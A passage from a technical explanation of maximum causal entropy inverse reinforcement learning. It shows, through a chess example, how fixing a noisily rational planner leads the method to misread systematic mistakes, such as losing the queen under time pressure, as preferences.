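Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. When the user reads the weights as preferences, the planner is soft value iteration with a fixed amount of noise and a fixed discount factor. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise describe maximum entropy methods as assuming one specific, noisily rational planner.

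This assumption rules out the indifferent planner, because the soft policy changes when the reward does. It also rules out the negated planner, because the soft policy makes better actions more likely, so the chess player who usually wins must want to win. It only partly rules out the greedy pair. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, the log-policy reward still fits, and excluding it requires restricting the features or putting a prior on the reward.

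The cost is that the method has to explain every systematic mistake as a preference. Suppose that, judging by the rest of the player's games, saving the queen in a certain position is worth 1 more than losing it. The soft policy then saves the queen 73 percent of the time. Under time pressure, the player saves it only 40 percent of the time. If the observer includes "loses the queen under time pressure" as a feature, its weight w has to satisfy

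w − 1 = log(0.6 / 0.4)

which gives w = 1.41. This is more than the 1 that the queen is worth, so an assistant who took the inferred reward literally would advise a hurried player to give up the queen. A simplicity prior might remove the feature if the player had been in this position only a few times. With enough games, the evidence for the feature would outweigh any fixed penalty on it, and the method would report that the player likes losing the queen.
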